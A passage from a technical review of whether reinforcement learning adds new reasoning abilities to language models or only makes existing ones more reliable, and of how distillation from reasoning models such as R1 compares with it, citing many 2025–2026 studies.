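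The base model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 results are better evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics questions that the mathematics-only training had not covered.

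Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the attempts reason soundly and get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the rest reason badly and get it 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above this and unsound ones 0.16 below it, so GRPO favours sound reasoning even though no program checks the reasoning. The argument fails if a bad method gets the right answer as often as a good one.

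This evidence counts against the claim that training adds nothing at large $k$, but it comes from two sets of 30 problems and relies on a small model to grade difficult mathematics. That model may also grade careful-looking text more leniently, and the trained model writes more text of that kind.

### Why rare solutions disappear

The fall in pass@256 has a fairly simple cause, according to Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a problem's success rate is $p$, a small increase in $p$ improves pass@k at the rate

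$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\Big[1-(1-p)^k\Big] \;=\; k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k=256$ and $p=1/8$, this is less than a trillionth. Once a model gets one answer in eight right on a problem, further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256. It can still make the model's most common solutions more likely and its rare ones less likely. Most updates in standard training are on such problems.

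Chen's team tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them, mostly early on, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model starts to solve new problems.

The team then trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, so the team gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group average. Training then made the sampled mistakes less likely and all other answers more likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version of the method scored 63.3 per cent at $k=256$ on the 2025 AIME, against 53.3 for the base model, but the difference is only three problems. On two larger tests it only matched the base model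 or beat it by 0.2 points. The results show more clearly that the method prevents losses than that it adds solutions. Some of the "unsolvable" problems were also probably just hard, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time.

A model may still be able to produce solutions that seem lost after reinforcement learning. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used the Countdown game, for which a program can list every valid solution. In one GRPO run on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 rose from 12 to 43 per cent, while the share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 47 to 27 per cent.

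In a separate PPO run, the researchers gave the trained model only the opening of a solution, such as "4 ×". For openings it rarely chose, its rate of completing a valid solution rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. The model could still finish these solutions but had almost stopped starting them. Blending its later layers with those of an earlier checkpoint recovered 37 per cent more solutions without lowering pass@1. Pass@k depends on what a model tries as well as what it can do, so a drop in pass@k is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability.

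The loss still matters in practice because, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out, repeated attempts and a checker are most useful on problems that a model can barely solve.

### Longer and more varied training

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference model so that the policy could keep changing. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed no matter how many times they sampled it. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged losses in pass@k. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the comparison is not with a plain base model.

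Longer training alone is unlikely to add abilities. In the run that Yue's team followed, more updates made pass@256 worse. But that run used 128 problems per update and went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. A wider range of problems may matter more than extra updates.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a clearer gain with help from a stronger model. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then ran three rounds in which each model first studied the stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, and then practised by reinforcement learning on problems chosen for difficulty. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build on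 a new idea once a model has one, but here the new ideas came from the stronger model's solutions.

### Combining known skills

None of these studies can establish which skills were new to Qwen, because nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what its pretraining text contained. Other researchers have therefore invented tasks that cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining text.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. One removes adjacent repeats, turning "aab" into "ab", and another puts brackets round every character. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately by fine-tuning. Then they hid the definitions and used GRPO to train the model on pairs, in which one function acts on the output of another. They tested it on functions left out of this second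 stage.

After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, accuracy on chains of three rose from about 5 to 30 per cent, and on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on both near zero. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs never raised accuracy on chains of three above 2.6 per cent.

The pass@k curves also differed from Yue's. For chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at $k=1$ to about 25 at $k=1{,}024$. For single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve, the lead shrank as $k$ grew. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic results came from tests on which base models already did well. The skill also carried over to Countdown, where a model that already knew the basics improved from 17 to 35 per cent on problems with three numbers after practising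 only on strings.

Two later studies disagree about where the ability to combine skills comes from. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models to write programs from 119 operations on coloured grids. They excluded pairs of operations that a single one could replace, as when two mirror reflections make a half turn. After fine-tuning on single operations only, GRPO produced no combinations. Fine-tuning on 250 examples of genuine pairs raised pass@64 on pairs from 0 to 33.6 per cent. Adding GRPO to such fine-tuning raised pass@k by about 2 points at $k=64$ but not at $k=256$ or above, and did not improve results on longer chains. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models progress from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the fine-tuning data had included two-part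 examples.

The results probably differ because Yuan's model could already solve some pairs before reinforcement learning, which gave the reward successes to reinforce, while the grid models trained only on single operations had essentially none. This doesn't explain why GRPO failed to lengthen the grid programs even after the models had been trained on pairs, which is still the best evidence against the optimistic view.

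*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) examines when reinforcement learning adds abilities and when it only makes existing ones more reliable. The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, so they knew everything in the training data. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points and also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

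Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to a new setting when about 1 per cent of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not when 0.1 per cent or less did. The models were tiny, and real pretraining text is far messier than the data in this study. Still, the result accounts for the findings on both sides, because Yue's team mostly tested problems that pretraining had covered well.

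Evidence from ordinary mathematics is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) found that practising two skills separately, such as greatest common divisors and polynomial roots, did not improve accuracy on problems that needed both, and that accuracy on problems needing a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined together. Accuracy on chains of three rose from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. The models could already solve many of these chains, so part of the gain is in reliability. Both results are consistent with models learning to combine skills mainly by practising combinations, as Yuan's experiment also suggests.

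### When reliability becomes an ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a reason why the two sides may be describing the same change. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. Raise the reliability of each step to 95 per cent and it succeeds about once in 13. Every step was already within the model's ability, but a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in 256 attempts is now one that it will almost certainly solve. (Like the earlier figures on compounding errors, these are only illustrative.)

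On the standard mathematics and programming tests, the evidence mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable. Base models of up to 32 billion parameters could already solve most of the problems that the trained models solved, but too rarely to be useful, and training made those solutions common. The controlled studies support the view that reinforcement learning can also build new abilities from skills the model already has, provided that the model sometimes manages to combine them.

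There is little evidence that reinforcement learning alone can give a model an ability it entirely lacks. The closest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where models learned to solve families of programming problems that they had failed in every one of many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent. But GRPO cannot start learning from failures alone, so some rare success or partial credit must have come first.

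### The mathematical results of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that training only makes existing abilities more reliable. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer check rules out a lucky guess. There was also no finished proof available to copy, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

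The result shows that current systems can do research mathematics of the highest difficulty. The models were far more powerful than any in the studies above, so the limits found in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model may not apply to them. But the result does not show which factor was responsible. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for about a century in total, and a search that large can find solutions that are extremely rare in any single attempt. Pretraining had also improved sharply by then, and a new proof can be a long combination of known techniques.

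Running the base model in the same system, with the same number of attempts and the same proof checker, would show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The published accounts do not include that comparison.

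## Can copying a reasoning model replace reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's rare good solutions common, a developer might get the same result by training the model to copy such solutions. This is the old argument for demonstrations, but before 2025 there were few demonstrations of long reasoning to copy. Textbooks print finished solutions and leave out the false starts. DeepSeek's R1 wrote out its reasoning in full, and anyone could download the model, so developers could now generate hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. It was not obvious that distillation would work for reasoning, because the models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 had picked up its style but not its accuracy.

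### Copying R1

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the most direct comparison, which used two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and the fine-tuned copy scored 72.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the scores were 40.2 and 57.2.

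Both models had the same starting point, but the student also benefited from reinforcement learning on a teacher about 20 times its size, and the comparison leaves out the resources used for that training. The student also had much more to learn from, because its examples averaged 5,355 tokens and gave it about 4.3 billion tokens to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score per attempt.

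Small models have particular trouble discovering good reasoning through reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on the AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they got longer. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5 per cent on the AIME. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve its distilled models substantially, but left that work to others.

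Copying R1 also had side effects. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested models trained to copy R1 on a mostly Chinese set of practical tasks. Overall scores rose by 1.63 per cent for the Qwen family and 2.65 per cent for Llama, but several models got worse at understanding text, extracting information or writing.

### A thousand examples or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how little copying would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each. They then removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven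 GPU-hours.

| Model | Solutions copied | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | None | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with longer reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

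For the fourth row, the researchers added the word "Wait" to the model's text whenever it was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. This sometimes led it to find a mistake, but the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions. On the AIME, the gain from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent amounts to two more problems solved, and s1's lead over DeepSeek's reinforcement learning is only one problem.

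The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random thousand, or on the thousand with the longest reasoning, lowered the AIME score by around 30 per cent. Correct answers mattered less, as Gandhi and colleagues had also found. A grading model marked only 53.6 per cent of the selected solutions as correct.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1 per cent on the AIME and 94.8 per cent on MATH. Earlier fine-tuning on about a hundred times as much data had produced scores of 6.5 and 59.2 per cent. They argue, much as LIMA did for style, that a model already has the knowledge it needs from pretraining, and that a few well-chosen solutions show it how to use that knowledge. On this view, reinforcement learning is a way to search for such solutions that takes a lot of computation.

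The small training sets suggest that the models already had much of the ability, since a thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. But they don't show that a thousand is always enough. Training on all 59,000 of Gemini's solutions did not substantially improve s1, while R1's student, with far more data, did much better. The difference may be due to the teachers. Gemini scored 60.0 per cent on the AIME and R1 scored 79.8, and each student came within about 7 points of its teacher. If this pattern holds more widely, s1 had little left to learn from Gemini and would have gained more from a better teacher than from more examples.

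Larger sets are still useful, especially for small models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) studied how to build them. Lambert reports that the project ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments and released 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science, with Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B as the teacher. Fine-tuning on these examples alone made a 7-billion-parameter model a strong reasoner.

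### Changed rules and forgotten skills

A student might match its teacher on familiar tests and still do badly elsewhere. Chu and colleagues (2025) argued this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tests is a card game in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24, for example (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that has only memorised the training rule will fail. Chu and colleagues concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning handle the new rule better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

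In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on the same game and then applied PPO, measuring accuracy under the changed rule along the way.

| Model | Best point during fine-tuning | End of fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11 billion parameters | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

PPO recovered about three quarters of the performance Llama had lost during fine-tuning and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, though Qwen had lost little. Neither model ended up better than it had been partway through fine-tuning, so stopping at that point would have worked at least as well, without any reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning went on for too long, PPO couldn't repair the damage. The experiment doesn't show whether PPO or fine-tuning generalises better from the same start, because PPO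 was always applied after fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Fine-tuning rotated these directions but hardly changed the amounts. Restoring the original directions in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy under the changed rule, again without reinforcement learning.

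Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting models, prompts and demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt without being shown the demonstration. A separate network measured how close each answer was in meaning to the human one, and closer answers earned higher rewards. After training the models on 100,000 general instructions, they tested them on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that the training did not target. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 32.95 per cent before training. Fine-tuning reduced this to 23.11, while reinforcement learning resulted in 32.72 or 34.15, depending on which network measured closeness. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did little to help on this exam, raising Llama's score only to about 24.5 per cent.

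Fine-tuning did improve all three models more than reinforcement learning did on a set of short programming tasks. The comparison is also flawed, because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times higher for fine-tuning Llama than for reinforcement learning. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so some of the forgetting may come from larger updates and not from copying.

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a general explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). Many policies can solve a new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, because it starts from answers the model already gives. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the demonstrations, however much they differ from its own answers. The more the model's outputs change, the more it forgets. This would fit Wang's results, and it suggests that a student should forget less if it copies text similar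 to its own.

### A reward hidden in fine-tuning

The 2026 survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the two methods are closer than their names suggest. The gradient of fine-tuning on a demonstration $y^*$ can take the form of a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(y = y^*)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

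The fraction acts as the reward. If the model produces exactly the demonstrated text, the reward is one divided by the probability of that text. Otherwise it is zero. A demonstration with a probability of one in a thousand therefore has a reward of a thousand. Fine-tuning gives the most weight to the text the model is least likely to produce, which may be partly why it causes forgetting.

Researchers can change this weighting without adding reinforcement learning. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each demonstration's loss by its probability, which cancels the division. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that this helped with mathematics but could let the model drift too far, so they added a KL penalty. With 100,000 mathematical demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 19.2 per cent on five tests after ordinary fine-tuning, 26.0 with the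 new weighting, and 30.5 with both the weighting and the penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning made almost no difference. On medical questions, with 10,000 demonstrations and an older Llama model, the new weighting alone was worse than no training, but the combination was again the best. So at least some of the weakness of copying comes from the loss function rather than from the demonstrations.

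Despite the formula, the methods are not interchangeable. A model would practically never produce a particular 5,000-token demonstration by chance, so reinforcement learning with this reward would never begin. Fine-tuning works because somebody supplies $y^*$. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining the methods, and found that applied studies from 2023 to 2025 increasingly did so. One approach uses demonstrations while the model is failing at a problem and rewards once it starts to succeed. Another gives the model the beginning of a good solution and lets it try to finish.

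### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation goes further and merges the two methods. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher then scores every token of it. If $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t \;=\; \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student adds the primes below 20 correctly as far as 58 and then writes "76" for 58 + 19. If the student gives "76" a probability of 40 per cent and the teacher gives it 1 per cent, the advantage is $\log(0.01/0.40)$, or about −3.7. The list of primes gets scores near zero because both models give it similar probabilities. Training therefore corrects the wrong sum and barely changes the list, whereas GRPO would penalise both.

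*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, in which this score replaces the comparison with the group average. The procedure is reinforcement learning, because the student learns from scores on its own outputs, but the aim is imitation, because the average score is highest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The method also resembles DAgger, except that the teacher only computes probabilities for text that already exists, which takes much less computation than writing a correction. The developer needs access to those probabilities, so the text that a commercial service returns is not enough.

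Some versions drop the policy gradient. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which presents an engineering model, compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. This is supervised learning on text the student wrote.

### Xiaomi's specialists

Xiaomi used on-policy distillation to address a problem related to forgetting, in which improving one skill makes another worse. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model with 309 billion parameters on millions of examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies, each on one kind of task, such as mathematics, search or programming. The programming copy was trained on about 120,000 tasks. Finally, the general model answered prompts of every kind, and the copy trained on each kind scored the tokens in the general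 model's answers.

By default, Xiaomi also added a reward for the result:

$$A_t \;=\; \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \alpha\, A_{\text{result}}$$

Here $A_{\text{result}}$ is an ordinary advantage, such as GRPO's, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second lets it depart from the teacher when that gives better results.

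| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In Xiaomi's reported results, the student beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, mostly by less than 2 points, and fell short on 4. These results are good, but they don't fully support Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain. In creative writing, the best "teacher" was the student itself before distillation, so the student scored lower after distillation than before.

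A copy trained by reinforcement learning was the best teacher on 6 of the 12 tests, including both mathematics tests and the software-bug test. Reinforcement learning produced those gains, and distillation then combined them in one model. Xiaomi proposes repeating the cycle by training the finished student into new specialists, which would then teach the next student.

The approach has spread quickly. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teacher models. For the later MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi included a frozen copy of the student among the teachers, to keep the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

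### Could people have written the first solutions?

Copying spreads an ability with little compute once there are solutions worth copying. Reinforcement learning taught R1 to produce the solutions that its student models copied. That doesn't show reinforcement learning was necessary, since people can also reason at length.

DeepSeek argues that human solutions are poor training data because they often leave out reflection and checking, and that copying people could limit a model to human ways of thinking. It reports that models trained on a strong model's outputs consistently do better than models trained on human-written data. But most human-written data consists of finished solutions, so this comparison does not test what would happen if people wrote down everything they thought, including their mistakes. Imitating people had worked well in Uesato's experiments on school problems, where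 a finished solution shows nearly every step.

A large company could have had people write a thousand long mathematical examples by hand, though the work would have been slow and expensive. The mathematical examples in R1's training set averaged about 6,100 tokens, so a thousand of that length would come to some four million words. Each member of a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, would have to write about 100,000 words while solving competition problems. Writing 800,000 such examples by hand would not be feasible even for a large company.

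However, s1 and LIMO had help that a team in 2022 would not have had. LIMO started with official solutions where they existed and added others, but it used R1 to find problems that were hard enough. s1 selected its thousand examples from 59,000 machine-written solutions, and a random thousand worked much less well. Both teams also knew from o1 and R1 that long reasoning was worth teaching.

Reinforcement learning could improve a model without another model's reasoning to copy. DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. That was a month before o1-preview, so Qwen's pretraining text could not have included the output of such models. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, and 18.1 against 4.6 on the 2025 AIME. Models trained on R1's output scored far higher.

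In a fair test, researchers would pay mathematicians to write down their thoughts as they work through a thousand hard problems, fine-tune a base model from before o1 on these records, and compare it with a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems. Copying people might well do better than reinforcement learning on problems at the level of the AIME, which many people can solve. It would be less useful for problems that nobody has solved, because people could demonstrate how to search for a solution but not the solution itself.
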